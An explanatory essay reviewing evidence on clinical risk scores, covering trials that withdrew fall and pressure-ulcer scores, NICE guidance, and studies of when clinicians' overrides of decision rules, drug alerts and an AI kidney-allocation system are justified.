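*Falls risk score removal does not impact inpatient falls* (Jellett, Williams and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in 20 wards of an Australian health service. The trial used the same stepped-wedge design as SCREEN, with wards switching in random order to a form without the score. Nurses still assessed each patient's individual risk factors and chose preventive measures. According to the trial's public registration, ANZCTR's *Does abbreviating patient falls risk screening in documentation impact on falls*, the shorter form would keep three questions, about recent falls, changes in cognition and declining mobility.

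*Divesting from a Scored Hospital Fall Risk Assessment Tool (FRAT)* (Morris, Haines and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that randomised ten private hospitals. Five kept a 0-to-10 score whose accuracy nobody had tested. The other five dropped it, and their staff used clinical reasoning to choose preventive measures from a checklist.

Each ratio in the table is the rate without the score divided by the rate with it, so a ratio below 1 means fewer falls or injuries without the score.

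| | Jellett and colleagues | Morris and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 months | 3 months |
| Ratio of fall rates (95% interval) | 0.84 (0.67–1.05) | 0.78 (0.64–0.95), adjusted |
| Serious injuries | Ratio 0.90 (0.26–3.09) | 3 without the score, 4 with it |
| Staff time | 36 seconds less per patient | Not reported |

The first trial's registration gives no non-inferiority margin. The researchers hoped for a 30% reduction in falls, but the trial had only a 70% chance of detecting one. Even so, the upper end of its interval for falls is only a 5% increase, which is reassuring. The interval for serious injuries runs from about a quarter to three times the old rate, so the trial provides almost no evidence about them. Staff completed the form for as many patients as before and identified as many preventive measures. By their own estimates, the shorter form would save about ten hours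 of paperwork per 1,000 patients.

Morris and colleagues set a margin of 2 extra falls per 1,000 bed days. This was generous because the hospitals using the score had only 3.84 falls per 1,000 bed days, so an increase of about half could have passed the test. The people who chose the margin had discussed hospitals with higher fall rates. The researchers therefore added two stricter margins, 1 extra fall per 1,000 bed days and a relative increase of 25%.

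Removing the score passed all three tests. The hospitals without it had 3.11 falls per 1,000 bed days, and the unadjusted intervals extended to 0.57 extra falls and a 22% relative increase. The paper reports injury rates of 0.7 per 1,000 bed days without the score and 0.9 with it, but its counts give about 0.8 and 0.9. The researchers had planned to time staff on both forms but stopped the timing early because people may work differently when timed.

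The adjusted ratio of 0.78 has simpler explanations than the score causing falls. Randomising only ten hospitals left the groups uneven. Patients' average age ranged from 50 to 67 at the hospitals that dropped the score, and from 61 to 73 at those that kept it. Staff at the hospitals that dropped the score also received training in the new procedure. PEDro, a database that grades physiotherapy trials, rates the trial by Morris and colleagues 4 out of 10, partly because the groups weren't comparable at the start.

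The bed-day counts are also odd. The hospitals without the score had 827 beds and recorded 73,392 bed days, while those with it had 800 beds and recorded 49,784. Over three months, the first group would have been about 97% full and the second about 68%. If the hospitals counted bed days differently, part of the gap in fall rates may not be real. The researchers adjusted for each hospital's fall rate a year earlier, which should remove some of these differences but probably not all.

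### Adding a score instead

*6-PACK programme to decrease fall injuries in acute hospitals* (Barker, Morello and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of the opposite change on 24 Australian wards. Nurses on half of the wards updated a nine-item risk score every shift. Each high-risk patient was to get an alert sign and at least one of five other measures, such as a bed alarm, a very low bed or supervision in the bathroom.

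Nurses on the programme wards did what the programme asked, using its score and measures three times as much as nurses on the other wards. Over a year and 46,245 admissions, there were 7.46 falls per 1,000 bed days on the programme wards and 7.03 on the other wards (ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 1.37). Injury rates were 2.33 on the programme wards and 2.53 on the others. An earlier study without randomisation, covering 271,095 patients at one hospital over nine years, found that injuries decreased after the programme began.

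The likeliest explanation is that the measures don't prevent many falls. In that case even a perfect score couldn't help by telling nurses who should get them, and removing the score would do little harm. Barker and colleagues questioned the continued use of risk scores, alarms and alert signs, but wanted hospitals to keep basic care such as helping patients in the bathroom. (The three falls trials aren't fully independent, since Terry Haines of Monash University is an author of all of them.)

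### Pressure ulcers

The evidence is thinner for pressure-ulcer scores. *Accuracy and clinical effectiveness of risk prediction tools for pressure injury occurrence*, a 2025 review of reviews, gives conflicting figures for the accuracy of the Waterlow scale, one of the best-known scores. In one analysis, the scale flagged 63% of the patients who developed an ulcer and 54% of those who didn't, barely better than picking patients at random. In another, the figures were 55% and 18%.

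Webster, Coleman and colleagues (2011), in *Pressure ulcers*, randomised 1,231 hospital patients to assessment with the Waterlow scale, the Ramstadius tool or clinical judgement alone. Staff had to use the assigned method, but the trial didn't prescribe any other change in care. Ulcers developed in 7.5% of the Waterlow group, 5.4% of the Ramstadius group and 6.8% of the group without a score. Neither these rates nor the way staff managed patients differed clearly between the groups.

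This trial was better conducted than Morris's, with a PEDro grade of 8 out of 10, but it was too small to show that the scores are useless. Compared with judgement alone, the risk ratio for Waterlow was 1.10, with an interval from 0.68 to 1.81, so the scale could still prevent almost a third of ulcers. Detecting a reduction of a quarter would have taken about 3,000 patients per group, and the trial had about 410. Cochrane's *Risk assessment tools used for preventing pressure ulcers* covers this trial and one other, and concludes that we can't be certain whether such tools make any difference.

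In contrast, one hospice study supports using a score. When staff used a modified score to decide which patients got a pressure-relieving support, 2.5% developed ulcers, compared with 22.4% when nurses chose for themselves. The study wasn't randomised, so the two groups of patients may have differed, but unlike Webster's trial, it linked the score to a physical treatment.

### Could the trials have missed a benefit?

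Supporters of these scores argue that filling in the form makes a busy nurse stop and think about the risk. *Utility of the Waterlow Scale in acute care settings* (2026) notes that researchers have seldom validated most pressure-ulcer scales in controlled trials, but it still treats such tools as crucial for screening patients and getting them suitable care.

The two withdrawal trials can't test most of this argument, because nurses in both still had a list of preventive measures after the score was removed. Neither trial shows that a hospital could safely abolish the whole form.

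The trials do provide some evidence about the effect of the score itself. Barker and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which fall-prevention programmes reduced falls by roughly 10%. If the score alone had that effect, removing it would increase falls by about 11%. The confidence interval in Jellett's trial excludes an increase that large. In Morris's trial, the adjusted interval excludes it but the unadjusted one does not. The score could still have a smaller benefit, or affect serious injuries, which were too rare to compare.

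Standardised care is harder to assess. A score might mainly help new or temporary staff, and an average across many wards could hide this benefit. Nurses who have used a score for years may remember its items after it is withdrawn. That knowledge could fade as staff leave, but the trials lasted only three and ten months, which may have been too short to show it. In Webster's trial, the same nurses may have cared for patients in all three groups and applied what they knew from the scales to everyone.

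### What NICE advises

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, now advises against both fall-prediction tools and suicide risk scales. Its guideline *Falls* (2025) tells staff not to use tools to predict a person's risk of falling. The committee found only very low-quality evidence, with sensitivity and specificity below an acceptable level. It also thought the tools could be a distraction, since they sort people into high and low risk without recommending any treatment.

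The guideline instead recommends offering a comprehensive assessment to every hospital patient aged 65 or over, and to those aged 50 to 64 with a risk factor, so staff have little need for a score to decide whom to assess. In the assessment, staff look for problems they can treat, such as poor eyesight or a drug that causes dizziness.

The University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment* explains that, under NICE's 2022 guideline on self-harm, staff should not use scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who goes home. According to NICE's *Rationale and impact*, the committee believed that the scales were inaccurate and that services could use a low score to deny someone care. The committee also rejected sorting patients into low, medium and high risk, because a label can suggest that a person's risk stays the same. The guideline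 recommends that staff instead ask what the person needs and how to keep them safe.

A low rating is poor grounds for refusing care, as a statistic from the University of Nottingham shows. Among people who died by suicide within a week of contact with mental health services, staff had classified 80% as low risk. The ratings may still have been informative. If staff had rated 95% of all patients as low risk, the remaining 5% would account for 20% of the deaths, and their risk would be nearly five times that of the low-risk patients. But a service that treated only that 5% would miss four out of five of the patients who died.

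NICE's evidence review, *Self-harm* (2022), found no evidence on the scales' effectiveness. In *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026) point out that the review's two studies only compared ratings by different kinds of staff. They add that services can also deny care without a scale, and that nobody has measured whether scales make this more common. Fazel helped develop some newer prediction tools, so he has an interest in the answer, but the criticism is fair. Refusing to ration care with an unproven scale is sensible, but the committee's decision not to recommend further research is harder to defend, because its claim that harms outweigh benefits rests mostly on its members' experience.

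### Why unhelpful scores persist

NICE expected its advice on falls to change little, because its committee believed that hospitals generally didn't use the tools. But *Multifactorial falls risk assessment and prevention in acute hospitals*, by Randell, Alvarado and McVey, studied wards at three English hospital trusts in 2021 and 2022 and found that screening for high-risk patients was common at every site, although national advice already favoured assessing each patient's individual risk factors.

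Part of the reason is documentation. *An overview of assessment tools* (2017) notes that clinical judgement can be hard to put into words and record, whereas a score fits in one box. A manager can check whether nurses filled in the box much more easily than whether they thought carefully about a patient. In the trusts that Randell and colleagues studied, nurses consistently completed the falls paperwork, as policy required, but staff in other professions rarely opened it.

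Fear of blame probably matters as well. Falls lead to complaints and sometimes lawsuits, and a completed form gives the hospital a record to show afterwards. Managers at the three trusts described a culture of learning from falls, but ward staff didn't always experience it that way. Randell and colleagues warn that a score can create a false sense that someone has dealt with the risk. In the United States, hospitals also face financial pressure because they don't get paid for treating serious injuries from falls on their wards.

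Scores also become part of a ward's routine. Nurses often gave extra supervision to patients with high scores, and staff meetings focused on the same patients. A hospital that drops the score needs another way to decide who gets extra supervision, particularly since the wards often had too few staff to provide it.

Experience on the ward is unlikely to break the habit. At the fall rates in Morris's trial, a full 30-bed ward would have a fall about every nine days with the score and every eleven days without it, a difference no nurse could reliably notice. But everyone would notice if a patient broke a hip soon after the form was withdrawn.

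## When clinicians override a score, are they right?

Staff who distrust a score usually can't withdraw it, but they can override it for one patient. It is hard to tell from that patient's outcome whether they were right. A doctor who orders a scan against a score's advice and finds a blood clot seems to have judged well, but may have ordered 200 such scans to find that one. Another doctor might have an excellent reason to scan a patient and still find nothing.

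To judge overrides fairly, we need to know what the score recommended, what the clinician knew at the time, what happened to the patients, and how bad each kind of mistake would have been. We also need to examine a group of overrides, because any single one can turn out well by luck.

### How often the score has to be wrong

If a score gives a yes-or-no recommendation, overriding it turns its errors into correct decisions and its correct recommendations into errors. Let q be the share of overridden cases in which the score was wrong, S the cost of following wrong advice, and O the cost of overriding correct advice. Overriding does more good than harm if:

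q × S > (1 − q) × O, which is the same as q > O / (S + O)

If overriding a correct score is as bad as following a wrong one, overriding helps only if the score is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. A score that is right for 90% of all patients can still be wrong in most of those cases if clinicians choose well when to override it, as in Meehl's example of the broken leg.

The threshold changes greatly when one kind of error is much worse than the other. Suppose missing a clot is 50 times as bad as doing a needless scan. Ordering scans against a score's recommendation is then worthwhile if more than 1 in 51 of those patients, about 2%, have a clot. Skipping scans that the score recommends is worthwhile only if more than 98% of those patients have no clot, so a doctor who is right to add scans may still be wrong to skip them.

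It is hard to test whether doctors are right to override a rule when even a small risk of injury would justify a scan. In the Canadian head-rule trial, the rule missed no important injuries, so none of the 141 scans that doctors ordered against its advice can have found one. But zero in 141 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 2%, which might justify scanning if a missed injury is serious enough.

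### Outcomes that nobody sees

A scan shows whether the patient had a clot. Without one, researchers have to follow the patient up to find out, and they may still miss a small clot. Studies based on scan results therefore include doctors who scanned against the rule's advice but not those who declined a scan it recommended.

Researchers can't fully solve this by adding diagnoses made later. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) found that in many studies of blood clots, the doctor's opinion or the rule's result influenced which further tests a patient had. Patients whom the doctor thought healthy may have been checked less thoroughly, which would make the doctor's judgement look better than it was.

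Overrides are even harder to judge when they concern treatment. A patient who takes a drug despite a warning and stays well might also have stayed well on the alternative, and no record contains both outcomes.

### Scans for blood clots in the lungs

The Wells score estimates how likely a patient is to have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. *Yield of CT Pulmonary Angiography in the Emergency Department* (Yan and colleagues, 2017) examines what happened when doctors at an American teaching hospital overrode advice based on the score. The study covered 2,993 CT scans of 2,655 patients between January 2011 and August 2013.

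According to Radiology Business' *When providers follow CDS guidelines, the odds of an acute PE finding*, the hospital's software calculated a score from 0 to 12.5 and recommended a scan for patients above 4. For everyone else it recommended first doing a D-dimer, a blood test. A normal result in a low-scoring patient makes a clot very unlikely. Doctors could ignore the advice, and they ordered 589 scans (19.7%) against it.

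| Patients scanned | Scans | Clots found | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice followed: score above 4, or 4 or less with a raised D-dimer | 2,404 | 270 | 11.2% |
| Advice overridden: score of 4 or less, no D-dimer test | 563 | 25 | 4.4% |
| Advice overridden: score of 4 or less, normal D-dimer | 26 | 0 | 0% |

The yield, meaning the share of scans that found a clot, was 4.2% for all overrides together. The odds of finding a clot were 51.3% lower than when doctors followed the advice, after adjustment for differences in the patients' risk factors. The result was similar when the researchers compared only patients who were unlikely to have a clot. (HealthDay's *Adherence to clinical decision support ups odds of acute PE ID* (2017) notes that one of the researchers had financial ties to Medicalis, a radiology software company, and a patent licensed to it.)

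Yan and colleagues concluded that hospitals might need stronger measures than alerts that doctors can ignore. But their comparison doesn't show that the doctors judged badly. When doctors followed the advice for low-scoring patients, they scanned only those with a raised D-dimer, so the blood test had already ruled out many people without clots. Most of the override group hadn't been screened this way.

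Suppose the D-dimer would have been normal in half of the 563 untested patients, and none of those patients had a clot. If the doctors had followed the advice, they would have scanned about 281 patients and found the same 25 clots, a yield of 8.9%. The odds of finding a clot would have roughly doubled with the same doctors and patients. A gap as large as the one in the study could therefore appear even if the doctors had overridden the advice at random.

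### Was a 4% yield too low?

Testing can also be worthwhile when the yield is low. *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism*, a trial protocol, explains the usual threshold for testing, a 1.8% risk of a clot. Below that, even a D-dimer test does more harm than good, because a positive result leads to a scan whose risks outweigh its benefits. In the formula above, a 1.8% threshold implies that a missed clot is about 55 times as bad as a needless scan.

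The override group's yield of 4.2% was more than twice the threshold, so the doctors were right that these patients, as a group, needed some kind of test. The software had also recommended testing, but starting with a blood test. On the assumption above, doctors would then have found the same clots with half the scans.

Richardson, Solomon and colleagues (2018), in *A Computerized Method for Measuring Computed Tomography Pulmonary Angiography Yield*, put the risk of kidney damage from the dye used in these scans at 14%, and the lifetime risk of cancer from a scan at up to 2.76%. At the 14% rate, the roughly 280 avoidable scans would have caused about 39 cases of kidney damage. On this evidence, the overrides were probably wasteful, mainly because doctors skipped a cheap test.

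The 1.8% threshold is only as reliable as the estimates of harm behind it. *Dual processing model of medical decision-making* estimates that treatment cuts the risk of death from a lung clot from 25% to between 2.5% and 7.5%, which saves about 20 lives per 100 clots treated. If every scan carried the highest cancer risk, and a cancer counted as heavily as a death, the formula would give a threshold of about 12%. Those assumptions are too pessimistic for most patients, but a young patient with a 4% risk of a clot might reasonably decline a scan.

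Other hospitals show the same pattern, though their yields differ. *Comparing ‘clinical hunch’ against clinical decision support systems* covers 1,566 scans at a teaching hospital in 2018 and 2019. The yield was 19% when doctors followed the steps based on the Wells score and 11% when they bypassed them. It was 15% when the records mentioned no rule and no D-dimer test, which the researchers took to mean that the doctor had acted on a hunch. *PrEdictive value of coMbined pre-test proBability and blOod gas anaLysis* reports that up to 95% of scans can be negative in low-scoring patients with a raised D-dimer, even when doctors follow the algorithm. A yield of 4% or 5% therefore doesn't in itself show bad judgement.

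Even the score's recommendation can be unclear. The Wells score gives three points if the doctor thinks an alternative diagnosis is less likely than a clot, and researchers who calculate it later from records may not know what the doctor thought. *The use of clinical decision rules for pulmonary embolism* found that a third of the scans at one hospital departed from the rule. After giving every patient the three points, the researchers still found that doctors had skipped a recommended D-dimer test in 18.7% of cases. They suggested that crowding, lack of time and easy access to free scans might explain this.

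A hospital can also make doctors follow the steps. *Mandatory adherence to diagnostic protocol increases the yield of CTPA* (Walen, de Boer and colleagues, 2016) describes a Dutch hospital where doctors had to calculate a Wells score and, if necessary, order a D-dimer test before a scan. The yield was higher than in an earlier group of patients. Screening out low-risk patients would raise the yield anyway, and a hospital could also raise it by scanning only the most obvious cases and missing the rest. Someone has to follow up the patients who weren't scanned to find out whether a higher yield is an improvement.

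### Drug alerts and alert fatigue

Prescribing software produces far more overrides. It applies fixed rules, such as warning a doctor who orders a drug listed as an allergy in the patient's record, and the doctor can usually dismiss the warning with a click. HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts* reports a review by Nanji and colleagues of 157,483 alerts on about two million medication orders. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 82,889 of the alerts, or 53%.

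National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* adds that the researchers classified 53% of overrides as appropriate on average. The average hides a very large difference between types of alert:

| Alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Alerts wrongly overridden, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
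| Kidney-related recommendation | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |

The last column is the share of alerts overridden multiplied by the share of overrides judged inappropriate. It is approximate because the researchers assessed only a sample of the overrides. Prescribers overrode both kinds of alert equally often, so a manager who monitored only the override rate would have seen no difference between them.

A likely explanation is that prescribers often know things about an allergy that aren't in the record, such as that the patient has since taken the drug without trouble. With kidney function, the software can check a laboratory result that a busy prescriber may not have looked at.

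Studies of hospital inpatients found a similar split. Healthcare Dive reports that staff at a hospital with nearly 800 beds overrode almost three-quarters of drug alerts, and that 40% of the overrides were inappropriate. Most overrides of kidney-related alerts were inappropriate, while most overrides of allergy alerts were appropriate. In a study of more than 150,000 allergy warnings in one health system, independent reviewers judged over 96% of the overrides appropriate (AHRQ PSNet, 2019). "Appropriate" here means that reviewers considered the decision reasonable, which is weaker evidence than knowing whether the patient was harmed.

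Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, describe alert fatigue as unavoidable when software produces many irrelevant alerts and few useful ones. If 95 of every 100 alerts don't matter, a doctor who reads each one carefully wastes most of that effort. The doctor learns to dismiss alerts by habit, including the five useful ones. Each dismissal seems reasonable given the doctor's experience of earlier alerts, but the habit removes the protection the alerts were supposed to give.

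Overrides often result from a fault in the rule that could be fixed. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions at a large teaching hospital, where prescribers overrode 88.2%. Pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. Half of the alerts were for a single combination of two kinds of blood thinner. The researchers traced false alarms to software that checked for interacting drugs over too long a period and did not use relevant patient data, such as ECG results.

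Some doctors who are recorded as overriding an alert are following its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) counted 6,551 overrides of 7,098 interaction alerts in a Saudi hospital. The most common reason, given for 33% of overrides, was that the doctor would monitor the patient as recommended. In another 27.1%, the doctor said they would adjust the dose as recommended. These doctors were prescribing the drug and taking the advice, but the software recorded only that they had dismissed the alert.

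### Doctors often match the rules

A good deal of emergency medicine research suggests that doctors' own judgement is about as accurate as the rules they override. Schriger, Elder and Cooper (2017; abstract in JournalFeed's *Decision Aids Rarely Beat Clinical Judgment*, 2017) reviewed every research article in *Annals of Emergency Medicine* from 1998 to 2015. They found 171 studies of how well a decision aid performed, counting both single tests and formal rules as aids. Only 15 of the 131 prospective studies compared the aid with unaided doctors. The researchers found six more comparisons published elsewhere, and the aid was superior to the doctors in two of the 21 comparisons.

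In *Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine* (Morgenstern, 2023), an emergency doctor reports that judgement was better in 29% of these comparisons and that results were equal or mixed in 46%. He suspects that even two results in favour of the aids is too many, because researchers who develop a rule have little reason to publish a comparison in which it does worse.

The largest single comparison, *Accuracy of Clinician Practice Compared With Three Head Injury Decision Rules* (Babl, Oakley and colleagues, 2018), followed 18,913 children with mild head injuries at ten centres in Australia and New Zealand. Of these children, 160 had an important brain injury. Doctors scanned 8.3% of all the children, including 158 of the 160. Of the three rules tested, PECARN would have identified 159 of the injuries, CHALICE 148 and CATCH 147. The researchers concluded that the rules had little to offer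 these doctors and might increase scanning.

First10EM's *Clinical judgement in pediatric head injury (Babl 2018)* gives several reasons for caution. Before deciding on a scan, the doctors filled in a study form that contained all the facts the rules use, and many of them probably knew the rules already. The study therefore compared the rules with doctors who had been prompted to consider the same facts, and it is weaker evidence of how unprompted doctors would do. The definition of an important injury also slightly favours the doctors, because one of its criteria, a hospital stay of more than two nights, counted only if a scan had shown an injury.

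Sanders and colleagues' 2015 review covers more conditions. It includes 46 comparisons from 31 studies that tested a rule and a doctor's judgement on the same patients. In 36 comparisons, the rule and the doctor missed a similar share of cases. The rule missed more in eight and fewer in two, and in those two it also raised more false alarms.

Sanders and colleagues attribute most of the differences to thresholds. One of their studies, of 607 emergency patients, shows how this works:

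| Method | Clots caught | Patients cleared | Clots among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's judgement | 54% | 73% | 6.3% |
| Wells score below 2 counts as low risk | 79% | 54% | 4.0% |
| Wells score of 4 or less counts as low risk | 59% | 74% | 5.5% |

With the stricter cut-off, the score catches many more clots than the doctors but clears far fewer patients. With the looser one, it does about the same as the doctors on every measure. Someone could therefore choose the cut-off to show either that the rule was safer than judgement or that it was only equal.

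### Fitting this with the older research

Grove and Meehl's studies and the newer studies of decision aids agree more than the headline results suggest, because ties are common in both. The formula did better in 64 of Grove and Meehl's 136 studies, the clinician did better in eight, and the other 64 were ties. The decision aids did better in two of 21 comparisons. Some of the newer ties also reflect small studies. Only 61 of the 607 patients in the table had clots, and the confidence interval for the doctors' 54% runs from 41% to 67%.

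The tasks also differ, and emergency medicine is a much better setting for developing good judgement. In many of the older studies, experts forecast something months or years away, such as college grades or success on parole. An emergency doctor judges a condition that the patient either has or doesn't have now, can examine the patient, and often learns the answer the same day.

Morgenstern guesses that doctors have absorbed the Ottawa Ankle Rules into their own judgement, so a new comparison between the rules and doctors' judgement would show less difference than the old ones did. He also argues that a rule built from the facts experienced doctors consider important can hardly beat those doctors. But in Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, a formula built from the doctors' own observations did beat them.

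Equal overall accuracy gives doctors less reason to override a rule than it seems to. When a doctor and a yes-or-no rule agree, they are right or wrong together, so any difference in accuracy comes from the patients on whom they disagree. Suppose the rule is right for 70 of 100 patients, the doctor is right for 60, and they disagree about 30. The rule is then right for 20 of those 30 and the doctor for 10, so a doctor who always overrode the rule would be right in a third of the disagreements. If the two were equally accurate, each would be right for 15. If all errors were also equally harmful, the doctor would gain nothing by always overriding the rule, and could do better than the rule only by knowing which disagreements to act on.

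There is little direct evidence on whether doctors are right when they override a score. Only five comparisons in the 2015 review tested a rule alone against a doctor who could see its result and override it. In two, the rule alone missed more cases. In the other three, both methods missed a similar share, but the rule alone cleared more patients in two of them. Allowing overrides seems to have prevented some missed diagnoses but led to some extra tests, which could be worthwhile if a miss is much worse than a test. None of the studies compared doctors using a rule with doctors judging unaided.

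### Using the reasons for overrides

Software often asks clinicians why they are overriding a recommendation, and the answers could help hospitals to improve the rule. The difficulty is that each system uses its own list of reasons. For the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*, drew up a common classification from 30 articles and 150 reasons supplied by six organisations. It has six categories:

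- the recommendation does not apply to the patient
- it arrived at the wrong time or in the wrong place
- the clinician disagrees with the evidence behind it
- the clinician is worried about its effect on the patient's health
- it conflicts with what the patient wants
- it is inconvenient or impossible to carry out

These categories call for different responses. If most overrides fall in the first category, the rule probably needs another input or exclusion. If clinicians mostly object to the timing, the rule may be sound, but the software may be showing it at the wrong moment. If a patient refuses a recommended drug, the override reflects the patient's choice, and the rule may need no change.

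In *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2025) turned the 28 subcategories into short reasons that a clinician or patient can select. They give the example of an alert about high opioid doses. If clinicians treating patients after surgery keep overriding it on the grounds that the benefits outweigh the risks, the hospital might raise the alert's threshold for short-term surgical pain.

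That would be a sensible use of the data if someone also checked what happened to the patients. The reasons are only clinicians' own accounts, and a tired doctor may pick whichever option closes the window fastest. If clinicians often agree that the benefits outweigh the risks, the threshold could be too low, or everyone on the ward could be prescribing too much. Cases in which clinicians followed bad advice are also missing from the override reasons, because nobody has to explain following advice. As of June 2025, the new list still needed pilot tests in hospitals.

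### Decide, defer or deviate

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, October 2026) examines the question of overriding at an earlier stage, before a recommendation reaches anyone. It studies deceased-donor kidneys in the United States, where nearly 30% of those recovered are never transplanted. Staff normally offer a kidney to patients in order of priority. If they expect a long series of refusals, they can offer it out of sequence to place it before it deteriorates, but this bypasses people higher on the list.

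The researchers trained two readable models, a decision tree and a short set of if-then rules, to predict whether a patient would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. They treated leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the normal sequence as twice as bad as going out of sequence unnecessarily. Under that weighting, going out of sequence is justified if the chance of acceptance within the first 100 offers is below two-thirds.

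Each model calculates a 99% confidence interval for that chance and makes a recommendation only if the whole interval lies on one side of two-thirds. If the models' recommendations conflict, or neither model makes one, the system defers the case. In a test on 21,574 kidneys, it made a recommendation for 93.5% and deferred the rest. In practice, human experts would review the deferred kidneys, but the study used a more complex model in their place.

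One of the learned rules puts the chance of early acceptance for a certain group of middling kidneys between 50% and 66%, so the system recommends going out of sequence. If the true figure is 58%, a coordinator who overrode that advice for 100 such kidneys would be right about 58 of them. The other 42 would be hard to place, and the researchers count each of those as one unit of harm, for a total of 42. Going out of sequence would have bypassed the list unnecessarily 58 times, at half a unit each, for a total of 29. By that weighting, the coordinator would do more harm than the rule despite being right more often.

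The system's choice of cases to defer is less convincing. Its recommendations matched what had happened for 85% of the kidneys on which both models gave the same recommendation. Where only one model gave a recommendation, the figure was 57% or 61%, depending on the model. The complex model was right for 70% of the deferred kidneys, so the system deferred some cases that were easier to predict than some it kept. A narrow confidence interval shows that the average for a group of kidneys is well established, but any one kidney can still be hard to predict.

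"Deviate" applies to the rules themselves. A rule that accurately predicts what staff did with past kidneys can also repeat their mistakes. The researchers had a language-model agent compare the 113 learned rules with medical literature. It recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of those eight concerned kidneys with a sudden injury. Staff had often struggled to place these kidneys, but recent studies suggest that such transplants can last as well as others.

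Reviewing 113 rules is far less work than reviewing 21,574 kidneys, and it can catch an error that people have made consistently for years. But the agent itself chose most of the literature and the criteria, and Pollack and colleagues describe the audit as a proof of concept that needs fuller clinical review. They also haven't tested how transplant staff would respond to the recommendations, including how often staff would override them.

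## Does a readable rule help clinicians notice its errors?

Overriding a score does more good than harm only if clinicians override it for the right patients, and a common argument for readable scores is that they help clinicians identify those patients. According to this argument, a clinician can read the rule, work out its result for a patient, see which facts it leaves out, and correct the result if one of those facts matters.

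The argument is strongest for a rule like CURB-65. A doctor treating the 40-year-old on chemotherapy can look up the five items, confirm that the total is 0 and see that no item concerns the immune system. The chemotherapy is therefore information the score leaves out, like the professor's broken leg in Meehl's example, and the doctor can take it into account without counting it twice. If a proprietary model rated the same patient as low-risk, the doctor couldn't tell whether the rating already reflected the chemotherapy.

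*Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools* makes a similar case, arguing that interpretable models are far less risky than opaque ones because users can judge their quality. Clinicians like readable scores too. In *Five essential features for adoption of clinical risk prediction tools*, which concerns a score for surgical risk in people with cirrhosis, one clinician had confidence in the score because it "includes the variables that I think would be relevant". But a clinician can approve of a rule in general without noticing when it is wrong for a particular patient, and finding the rule sensible may even make them more likely to follow it in that case.

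The second step can also fail. Doctors misapplied the Canadian CT Head Rule on about one in six forms, even though the criteria were printed in front of them.

### The same model with and without its formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the most direct test of the argument. It reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, who estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for with help from a statistical model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, but some people saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two of the facts or all eight. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price, so differences between the groups came almost entirely from how the researchers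 presented the model.

The two-fact formula was about as readable as a model can be. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a constant, and it explained 82% of the variation in prices. It also had a visible flaw, because it ignored the number of bedrooms. The fourth experiment included a one-bedroom apartment of 350 square feet with three bathrooms, and another of 788 square feet with one bathroom. The formula prices the first one higher by:

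2 × $350,000 − 438 × $1,000 = $262,000

The formula prices the smaller apartment higher, although the other is more than twice the size, because of two bathrooms that hardly anyone would want. A person who could see the formula had enough information to predict this mistake.

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. For each of another twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model overpriced both.

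People who saw the two-fact formula were clearly better at guessing the model's predictions than people who didn't, so the second step of the argument held up. The third step seemed to hold up too. People who couldn't see the formula apparently assumed that it would allow for the odd layouts, and their guesses about its predictions were too low.

But the people who understood the model better corrected it less. When the model overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw its formula stayed closer to its price than those who didn't. This table shows the gaps between the two groups in standard deviations, derived from the published test statistics. A positive gap means that people who saw the formula stayed closer to the wrong price.

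| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | 0.19 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimates before seeing any model | 0.01 |
| 4, no warning | 397 | No guessing of the model's prediction | 0.37 |
| 4, with warning | 403 | As above, plus a message about the odd layout | 0.00 |

These effects are modest. With a gap of 0.35, if we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the formula would stay closer to the wrong price about 60% of the time. The results were less consistent for the other odd apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw the formula did not stay measurably closer to the model's price, but their estimates were further from the apartment's sale price.

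Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, in which people who were busy reading the formula paid less attention to the apartment. The third experiment fits this explanation. The gap disappeared when participants priced all 12 apartments before seeing any model, which gave them a chance to notice the odd layouts first.

The fourth experiment tested the explanation by showing half the participants a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved estimates in both groups and removed the gap for the apartment in the table. For the 350-square-foot apartment, the gap fell from 0.35 to 0.16, which could be chance. This supports the overload explanation but doesn't prove it, since telling people where to look would help them whatever had made them miss the problem.

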